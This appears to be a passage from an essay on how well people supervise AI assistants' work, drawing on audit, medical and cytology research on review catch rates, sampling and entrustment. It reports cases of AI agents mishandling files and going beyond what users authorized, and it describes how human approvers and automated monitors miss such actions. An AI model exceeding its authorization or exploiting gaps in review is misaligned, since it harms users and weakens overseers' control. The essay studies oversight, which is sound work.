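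Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Workpaper Reviews*, tested a division of labor that these results might suggest, with seniors looking only for mechanical errors and managers only for conceptual ones. Among 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm, the specialized reviewers took longer on average and made more errors than those who reviewed everything. A firm that wants two people to check an AI assistant's work should probably ask both to look for any serious error.

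Inexperienced reviewers can miss most of the errors in a file. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, asked accounting students with an average of about seven weeks of audit experience to review workpapers on a fictional canoe company's investments. The file contained eight planted errors, and the students found about one each. Those who worked alone found 0.76 on average. Those who shared the room with someone playing an audit manager found 1.30, even though they knew she would not review their work. Practicing auditors would presumably do better, but every one of these students could truthfully have signed a statement that they had reviewed the file.

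### How review changes the work itself

Review can catch juniors' errors and also lead them to make fewer, which lowers the error rate in the formula. Gold and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors did better work when they expected someone to review it.

The form of the review affects this benefit. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared auditors who expected to discuss their work in person, those who expected electronic comments, and those who expected no review. Auditors who expected a meeting felt more accountable, made better judgments and relied less on the previous year's workpapers, but worked less efficiently. Those who expected electronic review were generally no different from those who expected none.

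In a follow-up experiment that matched preparers with reviewers, Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2007, *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*) found that preparers wrote poorer documentation when they expected electronic review. The reviewers did not recognize or compensate for the difference, so they made worse judgments. Reading on a screen may also directly reduce the number of errors reviewers catch. In *The effect of electronic audit environments on performance*, a study of 48 experienced auditors from a Big Four firm, those who worked with electronic files identified fewer planted errors than those who worked on paper.

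Supervisors normally review an AI assistant's work on a screen and without a meeting, the arrangement that did worst in these experiments. The assistant also has no career to protect. A firm could tell it that a partner will question every conclusion, but would have to test whether that lowered its error rate. Until then, the firm should assume that the sign-off's only value is in the errors the reviewer catches.

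### Whether signing by name improves audits

If accepting the blame makes people more careful, audits should improve when partners have to sign them in their own names, a rule several countries have introduced. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they estimate it from measures such as abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments large enough to suggest that a company is manipulating its profits.

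The most favorable evidence comes from the United Kingdom. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the first year in which UK partners had to sign audit reports. Abnormal accruals fell, companies became less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, and auditors issued more reports with reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. Comparisons with companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the conclusion that audit quality had improved.

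A similar requirement in the Netherlands had no such effect. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, compared Dutch audits before and after the requirement took effect, and with UK audits. They found no substantial change on several measures, and their statistical tests suggested they would have detected an economically meaningful effect.

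The US chose a weaker rule. Since 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a separate form filed with the PCAOB, but the partner still signs the audit report in the firm's name. Investor groups had wanted a personal signature, while the large firms argued that partners were already accountable and that naming them would increase their legal risk.

Studies of the US rule disagree, partly because they use different comparisons. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (*Audit partner identification and characteristics*, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose significantly in the rule's first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (*What's in a Name?*, 2019) also saw several measures improve when they compared the same companies before and after the rule. They then added control groups, including companies that had already been identifying their audit partner at shareholder meetings. On eight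 of nine measures of quality, companies newly covered by the rule did not improve significantly more than the controls. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had disclosed early, but not significantly relative to another control group.

The study by Cunningham and colleagues is the better test, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from that of other changes that year. Investors also seem to have learned little from the names. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared.

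Naming audit partners publicly may have made some of them more cautious without making them more accurate. In *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting*, Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2022) studied going-concern warnings, in which an auditor doubts that a company can stay in business. Auditors issued more of these warnings after the US rule on naming partners took effect, and more of the warnings were false alarms. A supervisor who is personally answerable for an AI assistant might likewise reject more of its good work.

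Laboratory evidence for signatures is more favorable. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*, by Blay, Gooden and colleagues, describes an experimental audit market in which naming the auditor reduced misreporting and adding a signature reduced it further. The effect came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms. This is plausible evidence that a signature discourages people from passing work they know is bad, but not that it helps them notice errors. A firm may have good reasons to make a named person responsible for every AI-drafted document, but it should not expect this to increase the share of errors caught by much.

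### Why catch rates fall

A reviewer usually sees the preparer's conclusion before examining the evidence and may stay too close to it, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an experiment in which reviewers learned whether the preparer had liked or disliked the client's controller, the person in charge of its accounts. The preparer's opinion could lead reviewers to widely different recommendations.

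Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, found a similar effect among subordinates. Auditors who learned a partner's view before evaluating the evidence interpreted individual items as more consistent with that view, without the partner having to pressure them to agree. A lawyer who starts with an AI assistant's confident summary of a contract is in much the same position. Reading the key clauses first should help, although it uses up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

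Familiarity with the preparer can also influence a review. In *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, Tan and Jamal (2001) studied real teams of managers and seniors, all rated outstanding or average by their firms. Each manager evaluated memos by one outstanding and one average senior, first with the names visible and later with the names hidden. Average managers gave the outstanding seniors' memos higher marks only when they could see the names. Outstanding managers didn't show this bias. Because the named round always came first, some of the difference could come from reading the memos again, but rereading is a weaker explanation for why the two groups of managers differed.

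A reputation earned on one task can make a reviewer too lenient on another. The risk is greater with AI assistants because their performance varies so much between tasks. A partner who has seen an assistant write 50 excellent case summaries may check its first damages calculation too leniently. Hiding the author's name doesn't help much when the assistant drafts everything.

Reviewers under time pressure may skip checks. In *Inappropriate Audit Partner Behavior* (1996), about 25% of the partners and senior managers who answered a US survey had seen a partner review workpapers inadequately at least once. The evidence that time pressure leads auditors to sign off too early is less clear. Bernardi and Arnold, in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, gave 152 managers and 342 seniors a scenario about an auditor working against a time budget. They estimate that auditors may underreport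 their hours in more than 67% of overtime situations. Auditors with a history of budget problems were more likely to underreport their hours, but no more likely to sign off prematurely.

Rare errors are difficult for a different reason. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every tenth document is regularly reminded what mistakes look like and why the job is worth doing. If only one document in 500 has a mistake, the reviewer can work for days without finding anything, and each careful reading seems wasted. As an assistant makes fewer errors, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

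Automation complacency is a reviewer's declining vigilance toward a system that is usually right. Familiarity with the system and the rarity of its errors both contribute. Checking a reliable system less can be reasonable, since a supervisor's time is limited and other work may be riskier. It becomes a problem when the reviewer checks less than the risk justifies, or keeps signing off as if the checks were as thorough as before.

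### People reviewing AI's work

Few controlled experiments have yet tested how well people review AI output. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on code changes written largely by AI, calls for such experiments on reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to defer to automation.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers checked code with the help of AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. A firm that counted every problem found would have recorded a success, even though no fewer serious errors had escaped.

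In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful as they got used to their AI agents. They clicked past permission prompts they recognized, and when they were in a hurry they sometimes did not review the agent's work at all. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any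 instructions. These are all reports of failures, so they do not show how often users stop a bad action.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had also stopped answering prompts at all, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and that users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

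A high approval rate could mean that the agent rarely asks to do anything harmful, or that users are not reading the requests. A supervisor cannot tell which from the approval rate alone, because the share of requests that users reject depends on both the error rate and the catch rate. The table shows three very different situations that all produce a 97% approval rate, assuming for simplicity that users never reject a good request.

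| Share of requests that are bad | Catch rate | Share rejected | Bad requests approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| 6% | 50% | 3% | 30 |
| 22% | 13.6% | 3% | 190 |

Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, noting that they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. These figures show that people are willing to say no to the agent, but the difference between them is weak evidence of inattention. A user may reject a perfectly safe plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

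*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in a framework that gives an AI agent more freedom as people correct it less. The paper warns that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. It recommends monitoring the reviewer with "periodic seeded checks", which are errors planted for the reviewer to find.

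### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm can measure a reviewer's catch rate by adding work with known errors to their normal queue and counting how many they find. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

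The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automation complacency would produce a decline like this, but tiredness and boredom could also explain it.

Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for this feature, and the testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work because they were not protecting their own code. The 13.6% figure does not transfer directly to a partner reading a contract. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, so the result is strong evidence that routine approval can catch very few problems.

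The automated check's catch rate also depends on the test. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic acknowledged that the check might be a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

A law firm could run a similar test on a smaller scale. Each month, someone other than the reviewing partner would alter a few AI-drafted letters, for example by changing a deadline or leaving out a condition the client asked for. The partner would review them along with the rest, and a colleague would remove or correct every altered letter before it went out. The firm should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when or where. Knowing this may make them more alert, which is useful if the practice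 is permanent.

The number of planted errors limits how precise the result can be. If a partner catches 12 out of 20, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. A small firm may have to combine results from several months or reviewers before it learns much.

Once the firm has measured the partner's catch rate, it can also estimate the assistant's error rate. Suppose the partner corrects serious errors in 30 of 1,000 real documents and catches 60% of the planted ones. The documents probably contained about 50 serious errors, and the partner missed about 20. If the partner had caught only 10% of the planted errors, the same 30 corrections would imply about 300 errors. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, but only in the first is the assistant fairly good and the reviewer reasonably attentive.

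This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the assistant's real mistakes in kind and difficulty. A wrong date is much easier to invent than a subtle error of legal reasoning. Since audit reviewers differ in how well they catch mechanical and conceptual errors, a firm that plants only wrong dates could greatly overestimate how well its partners catch bad advice. Using errors from the firm's own past cases would make the test more realistic.

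Firms should also be careful about punishing reviewers for what they miss. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors what they would do after discovering an error in a file that had already passed review. Auditors were more willing to report mechanical errors in an office that treated errors as something to learn from than in one that assigned blame, but this did not hold for conceptual errors. A partner who fears the results of planted-error tests may be less likely to admit to a real error found after sign-off.

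### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another person checks a sample of the same work without seeing the first reviewer's corrections or verdict. Nobody has to invent realistic errors, because the reviewers are looking for ones the assistant actually made. The second reviewer has to be blind to the first reviewer's conclusion because of the anchoring Wilks found.

The firm can estimate the first reviewer's catch rate from the errors the second reviewer finds. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors in a batch and the second finds 25, including 15 that the first also found. The first reviewer caught 15 of the second reviewer's 25 errors, or 60%. If the first reviewer caught 60% of all the errors in the batch, there were about 30 ÷ 0.60 = 50. The two reviewers found 40 different errors between them, so both missed about 10.

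This calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. Anthropic's experiment can be used to test that assumption, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Here the automated check serves as the second reviewer. It blocked 937 commands. The testers had approved 800 of these and caught the other 137, or 14.6%, which is close to their true catch rate of 13.6%.

But the testers and the automated check tended to miss the same commands. Of the 116 that the automated check allowed, the testers stopped only six, or about 5%. Adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

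When two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, a blind second review overestimates both of their catch rates. Two partners with the same training may overlook the same outdated rule, and the firm would count the brief as clean. Planted errors can expose this problem if whoever plants them knows the rule is outdated. Neither method reveals an error that nobody at the firm could recognize.

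## How much supervision is enough when output grows

An assistant can multiply its output overnight, but its supervisor's working hours stay the same. Supervisors can adjust how closely they watch each case, how many workers they cover at once, and what share of the work they check. Medicine has the best evidence on all three. Hospitals have run randomized trials of closer supervision, researchers have compared anesthesiologists who cover different numbers of operations at once, and US regulators limit how many slides a person may examine in a day.

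### Watching each case more closely

In 2018 Finn and colleagues published a randomized trial of closer supervision on the general medical wards of a large academic hospital. Over nine months, 22 attending physicians worked under two arrangements in random order. They either joined the residents' work rounds on patients already on the ward or stayed away but were available if needed.

The researchers counted 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when attendings joined the rounds and 107.6 when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about a fifth of the time. But the attendings' presence did reduce how long interns (first-year residents) spoke, from an average of 64 minutes to 55, and more interns felt that they were inefficient and lacked autonomy.

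Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, tested closer supervision of residents treating much sicker patients. For a year, they randomly chose the weeks in which an intensivist, a senior doctor who specializes in intensive care, stayed in the unit overnight with the residents. In the other weeks, the residents could telephone an intensivist at home. Among 1,598 patients, 19% of those who had an intensivist present on their first night died in the unit, compared with 18% of the rest. Patients also left the unit at almost the same rate under both arrangements. The researchers found no significant benefit even for the sickest patients or in the months when the residents were least experienced.

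Closer supervision may still help, because neither trial rules out a benefit. In the ward trial, the error rate was 15% lower with the attending there, but the trial was too small to tell whether that was a real improvement. Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor who summarized the trial for colleagues, drew a stronger conclusion than the data support, that the attending's presence "does not improve patient safety". Ciarkowski also notes that the trial took place at a single center whose training program emphasizes residents' autonomy. The intensive care trial was large enough to show that a 20% change in the rate of discharge is unlikely, but its results for deaths are compatible with anything from a 10% reduction to a 28% increase.

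Both trials also compared close supervision with ordinary supervision, so neither tested having no supervision. In Kerlin and colleagues' unit, residents on their own at night had to discuss every new admission and critical event with a senior doctor within an hour. On a typical night they made about two calls to the intensivists at home and two to the fellows, doctors training in intensive care. The trial therefore suggests that a senior doctor in the building adds little when well-trained residents already call for help. It doesn't support leaving an AI agent unattended unless the agent is about as good as those residents at recognizing when to escalate.

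Doctors in both trials thought closer supervision helped. All the attendings in the ward trial rated the quality of care favorably when they joined the rounds, compared with 80% when they did not. Most residents who answered Kerlin and colleagues' survey said night-time intensivists improved care, although fewer than half replied and the questions were positively worded. A firm that adds a human reviewer to an AI system will probably feel safer too, so it should measure whether errors fall.

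With an AI assistant, the training argument against close supervision falls away, and the main cost is the supervisor's time.

### Covering several workers at once

US anesthesiologists often direct the anesthesia for several operations at once, while a nurse anesthetist or another anesthesia clinician stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) used records from 23 US hospitals to examine whether the number of overlapping operations matters. The researchers matched 578,815 patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital, then counted how many patients died within 30 days or had one of six kinds of major complication.

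After adjustment for risk, 5.06% of patients died or had a major complication when the anesthesiologist covered an average of one to two operations, compared with 5.25% for two to three and 5.75% for three to four. That is about seven more patients per 1,000 at the highest of these loads than at the lowest.

The study was not randomized, so part of the difference could have another cause. Hospitals may stretch their anesthesiologists on the same days that nurses and surgeons are stretched. The study could also understate the risk if schedulers assign four rooms to one anesthesiologist mainly when the patients look easy. In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist there, says that covering four rooms is possible but should be reserved for situations that doctors think are safe. He adds that the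 findings need replication and that any added risk has to be weighed against lower costs and better access to surgery.

The anesthesia results are consistent with the two trials. A junior may do well with a supervisor who is a phone call away, but only if the supervisor is free to answer. Suppose each operation requires the anesthesiologist 10% of the time, at unpredictable moments. If an anesthesiologist covers two rooms and is busy in one, there is a 10% chance that the other needs help. With four rooms, the chance that at least one of the other three needs help is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. On the same assumptions, when a person is helping one of 20 AI agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the others needs help.

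A high ratio is safer for many AI agents than for patients because the agents can wait. A coding agent that pauses until its supervisor is free loses only time. However, this works only if the agent stops when it should and the supervisor doesn't approve requests faster when the queue is long. The anesthesia figures are a closer comparison for an agent negotiating with a customer in real time.

Supervision also does not bring a junior's work up to the supervisor's standard. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* found that, at a single center, residents and interns working under an attending had a markedly higher risk of medication errors than attendings who handled cases themselves. Errors occurred in about 0.1% of cases, and none caused permanent harm. The figures depend on staff reporting errors, so the true rates may be higher.

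### Why cytology laboratories have both a cap and a second check

Cytology laboratories examine Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix, for cancer or changes that could lead to it. A specialist called a cytotechnologist checks each slide under a microscope. The work resembles reviewing the output of a good AI assistant because there is a lot to check, nearly all of it is fine, and missing a problem can be serious.

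US laboratories must limit how many slides each person examines and must recheck some of the results. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces these rules to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* story about "Pap mills" that gave their staff an incentive to rush. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the following year. Before the reforms, some cytotechnologists were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

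The current US federal rule, in the online eCFR, limits each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours. Those 100 slides must take at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes each, and someone who screens for only four hours may examine only 50. The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set an individual limit for each screener, based on that person's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. Some states are stricter, including New York, where a standard in the Wadsworth Center's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) limits screeners to 80 gynecologic slides a day.

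The federal rule also requires a second look at some of the work:

- The technical supervisor must confirm every gynecologic slide that a screener considers abnormal.
- A qualified second person must review at least 10% of the gynecologic cases that screeners judged negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The selection is random but has to include some patients at higher risk.
- When a patient turns out to have a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must go back over her negative slides from the previous five years.

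The cap is meant to prevent mistakes caused by fatigue or haste, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency. The 10% rescreen can reveal a screener who is careless even at 40 slides a day, which the cap cannot, and it gives the supervisor evidence for setting each screener's own limit. But without a cap, a laboratory could let its screeners rush and rely on a check that covers only one negative case in ten.

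The CDC explains how rescreening measures what screeners miss. Suppose a laboratory examines 1,000 slides, finds 20 abnormal ones, then rescreens the other 980 and finds five more. It missed 5 of 25 abnormal slides, so its false-negative rate is 20%. The CDC puts the lowest achievable rate for manual screening at about 5% and considers a rate above 20% a possible sign of trouble. The rescreened slides have to be selected at random, because checking only high-risk patients is a good way to find problems but can't give the laboratory's overall rate.

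Rescreening 10% of negative slides is a weak test of one person's accuracy over a short period. In the CDC's example, it would cover only 98 of the 980 negative slides and would have a 59% chance of missing all five of the missed cases. A laboratory has to combine many months of results before it can judge how accurate one person is.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The laboratory in the CDC's example was correct on 99.5% of its slides but missed a fifth of the abnormal ones. Yet the CDC uses a similar accuracy figure, from a Rhode Island hospital, to show that rescreening everything is rarely productive. In 1993, after federal inspectors found substantial deficiencies at the hospital's laboratory, the hospital reviewed almost 30,000 slides and found that the laboratory had been correct in 99.4% of cases.

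The cap has weaknesses too. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on cytology, told Paxton that its numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing." She also worried that laboratories would treat the limit as a quota, although the regulation forbids using it as a performance target. Another pathologist, Robert Bredt, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists have their personal limit set at the maximum, which suggests that few laboratories adjust it to the individual. Bredt had also never seen a laboratory notice for itself that someone had exceeded a limit, and he found the violations by using a calculator during inspections.

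Even so, Moriarty considered workload limits one of the main reasons cytology had improved since 1988. Firms that use AI could copy the general design. For example, a lawyer could read every document an assistant marks as relevant to a case, check a random share of those it marks irrelevant, and work under a daily limit based on the lawyer's own measured catch rate.

### What happened when machines began to help

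Cytology also provides an example of software that makes reviewers faster. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a system that selects 22 areas of each slide for the cytotechnologist to examine. The cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative if those areas look normal, but has to examine the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. The FDA set the daily limit for this system at 200 slides, twice the manual limit.

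Many studies found that systems that help cytotechnologists screen slides led them to detect more abnormalities. But Elsheikh (2012) said in a presentation on workload that the most striking result was higher productivity. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed individual cytotechnologists as they used such a system to screen more slides. The cytotechnologists' accuracy fell significantly when they screened more than 100 a day.

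Elsheikh summarizes a review of earlier studies that found a similar pattern. Workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. The system consistently helped people find more high-grade abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above 103. Laboratories could use the system to examine slides more carefully or to examine more of them, and at high volumes they lost the gain in detection.

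The way laboratories count slides makes this harder to see. Since 2010, a slide on which someone examines only the selected areas has counted as half a slide, and one that also needs a full examination has counted as one and a half. A cytotechnologist can therefore look at 200 slides and record a workload of 100. The accuracy studies counted every slide as one. A firm that sets a limit on AI-assisted reviews should make sure its limit and evidence use the same unit.

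### What a random sample can find

Suppose that an AI assistant writes 1,000 letters demanding payment of debts and gets the interest wrong in 1% of them. A supervisor checks a random 10%, or 100 letters. Each letter has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 100 are sound is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The supervisor will see no sign of the fault about 37% of the time, or 35% if exactly ten of the 1,000 letters are wrong. This assumes that the supervisor recognizes every mistake they see. A supervisor who catches only 60% of such mistakes has about a 55% chance of finding none.

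If a fault affects 1% of letters, the supervisor needs to sample about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty letter. That number hardly changes as a large batch gets larger, so 300 letters are almost as informative about a batch of 100,000 as about one of 10,000. Checking a fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule. Ten percent of a batch of 200 is only 20 letters, and at the same fault rate there is an 82% chance that all of them will be sound.

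Checking a sample corrects very few errors directly. A supervisor who reads 10% of the letters and catches 60% of the errors in them removes 6% of all the errors. The main benefit comes from finding a fault that repeats. If one wrong letter reveals that the assistant miscalculates interest after a partial payment, the firm can search for every letter with a partial payment and correct them all. Sampling therefore works well when an assistant makes the same mistake under the same conditions, but catching a fact invented in a single letter doesn't help the firm find other errors.

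The timing of the check matters as well. Cytology laboratories finish their 10% review before they report the results, so they can still correct any errors they find. A firm could likewise hold back a batch of letters until someone has read the sample. If it sends them first, it may have to write to hundreds of debtors to withdraw a demand.

### When output outgrows attention

In an earlier example, a partner reviewed 1,000 documents with a 5% error rate, caught 60% of the errors and let 20 escape. Now suppose that a better assistant makes serious errors in only 1% of its documents but produces 10,000 of them. If the partner used to spend six minutes on each document, or 100 hours in all, the same 100 hours now allow 36 seconds each. Suppose that the hurried partner catches 30% of the errors:

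10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.30) = 70

Seventy documents now go out with a serious error, up from 20, even though the assistant is five times as accurate as before. Each client is better off, because the chance that a given document is wrong has fallen from 2% to 0.7%, but the firm is responsible for more mistakes. To get back to 20, the partner would have to catch 80% of the errors while spending 36 seconds on each document. Reviewers in the audit experiments had far more time and caught 75% at best.

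The firm could hire more reviewers, though that would use up some of the labor the assistant saved. Otherwise it has to cap the volume, choose what to check based on risk, automate part of the review, or accept that reviewers will miss more errors. The table compares these choices, assuming the partner still has 100 hours, enough to read 1,000 documents carefully and catch 60% of their errors.

| What the firm does | Documents released | Serious errors that escape |
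|---|---|---|
| Partner skims everything | 10,000 | 70 |
| Cap the volume at 1,000 and read every document carefully | 1,000 | 4 |
| Read a random 1,000 carefully | 10,000 | 94 |
| Read the riskiest 1,000 carefully, if they contain half the errors | 10,000 | 70 |
| Read carefully 1,000 documents that software flags, if they contain 80% of the errors | 10,000 | 52 |
| Accept the errors and review nothing | 10,000 | 100 |

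Capping output lets through by far the fewest errors, but 9,000 documents do not get written. That loss is small if they were routine memos nobody would have read, but large if they were letters for people who could not otherwise afford a lawyer.

Reading the riskiest tenth carefully catches more errors than skimming everything only if that tenth contains more than half of the errors, because the careful partner catches twice as large a share of the errors in what they read. The case for careful reading is stronger when some errors are more serious than others. A firm may reasonably prefer missing 20 wrong dates in internal summaries to missing one wrong deadline in a lawsuit. It should still check a few documents at random, since it may be wrong about which ones are risky.

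Automated review has to be selective as well as sensitive. If the software flagged 5,000 documents instead of 1,000, the partner would have just over a minute for each and would be back to skimming. (Whether AI can be trusted to review AI is a separate problem.)

Letting more errors through review is sensible when they do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as a clumsy sentence in an internal note. But firms can also let more errors through without deciding to. If output grows and nobody changes the review process, the partner keeps signing everything but reads less and less of it, and the firm's records look the same as before.

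### How organizations have chosen for AI work

According to press reports in March 2026, Amazon told junior and mid-level engineers, after a series of outages, to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted code changes. This puts experienced people where the risk seems highest, but it also makes their time the bottleneck. A senior engineer who reviews eight colleagues' work, at three changes each per day and 15 minutes per change, needs six hours a day. If AI tools double the number of changes, reviewing them with the same care takes 12 hours. The engineer can then either let changes wait, which caps output, or rush to clear the queue, which makes the sign-off a formality. A daily limit on reviews, like the one in cytology, would make rushing less likely.

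Anthropic's auto mode combines automated review with a choice based on risk, since the company still recommends that people check high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

Garfield, an English law firm that helps businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts, limits what its AI may do and checks the results. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized it in 2025 to provide legal services through AI, after seeking assurance that the firm had ways to check the quality of its work and manage the risk of invented material. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and it may not propose case law, the kind of content at issue in *Ayinde*. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces.

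One of Garfield's founders planned to check every output at first and move to sampling later. Small debt claims suit this approach because the letters are similar, so a fault in one is likely to appear in others. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how long the full check would need to last. If a careful solicitor found no serious errors in the first 300 letters, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. At 10,000 letters a year, that could still mean up to 100 with serious errors.

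## How supervisors decide to entrust a task

Before a firm like Garfield moves from checking every letter to checking a sample, someone has to decide that its system is ready. Doctors who train other doctors make similar decisions every day. Medical educators have studied how they do it and call the decision entrustment, which means letting a trainee do a defined task with a stated amount of supervision.

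### How entrustment differs from trust

Trust is an attitude that medical educators often define as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The definition comes from a 1995 management paper by Mayer and colleagues. *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care* (Gin, Tsoi and colleagues, 2021) defines entrustment as a supervisor's decision to transfer responsibility for a task to a trainee. An attending may trust a resident and still keep a very sick patient herself, or hand a patient to a resident she barely trusts because nobody else is free.

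Competence is an ability that a trainee has whether or not anyone relies on it. An assessment is a judgment, often a score, of how well the trainee did work that someone has already seen. Entrustment concerns future work, and Ten Cate and Chen (2020) point out in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* that the supervisor has to think about what might happen when nobody is there to observe, help or intervene. A resident could score well for neat stitching and still not be entrusted with an operation because the surgeon doubts that the resident would admit to a bad stitch.

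Assessors also seem to judge more consistently when asked about supervision. According to *Entrustability Scales* (2016), scales built around clinicians' everyday entrustment decisions are more reliable than abstract ones.

A supervisor who entrusts a task can usually still step in. In *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) treat this as a main difference between entrustment and trust in general. The supervisor's ability to step in also gives the trainee a duty to call for help, since she can do so only if she knows something is wrong.

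### Defining the task

In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed dividing a profession into entrustable professional activities (EPAs). An EPA is a unit of work that a supervisor can hand over fully once the trainee has shown they can do it unsupervised. In *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, ten Cate and Taylor stress that an EPA describes work, not a person. Removing gallbladders is an EPA, while manual skill and judgment are the surgeon's competencies.

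An entrustable professional activity (EPA) has a clear beginning and end, and its result "does not have to be checked again." Writing a list of possible diagnoses is a good exercise for a student, but it is not an EPA if a supervisor always reviews the list before anyone acts on it. A student nurse who takes a temperature and records it without a second check is performing a very small EPA. By this standard, a firm whose partners reread every AI draft has not fully entrusted drafting to the assistant, even if they use it heavily.

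Ten Cate and Taylor recommend describing each EPA in eight sections. The table shows these sections for cataract care and, by analogy, for an AI assistant that drafts debt letters. The cataract title and risks come from their guide, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Section | Trainee eye surgeon | AI assistant at a law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Managing patients with cataract | Drafting first demands for unpaid invoices |
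| Specification and limitations | Assessing patients, operating and following up; excludes children | Reading the invoice and contract, calculating interest and writing the letter; excludes disputed debts |
| Risks in case of failure | Torn lens capsule, infection, detached retina, poor focus afterward, anxiety and cost | Wrong amount, wrong debtor, a claim the client has to withdraw |
| Most relevant competency domains | Medical expertise, communication | Contract law, arithmetic |
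| Required knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Anatomy of the eye, microsurgical skill, empathy, a number of supervised operations | Correct results on the firm's past cases, and a record of stopping when a document is missing |
| Information sources | Observed operations, case discussions, patients' results | Blind second reviews, planted errors, activity logs, complaints |
| Supervision level expected at each stage | Supervisor in the room at first, unsupervised by the end of training | A solicitor approves every letter at first, then samples |
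| Expiry if not practiced | After a year without operating | When the developer changes the model |

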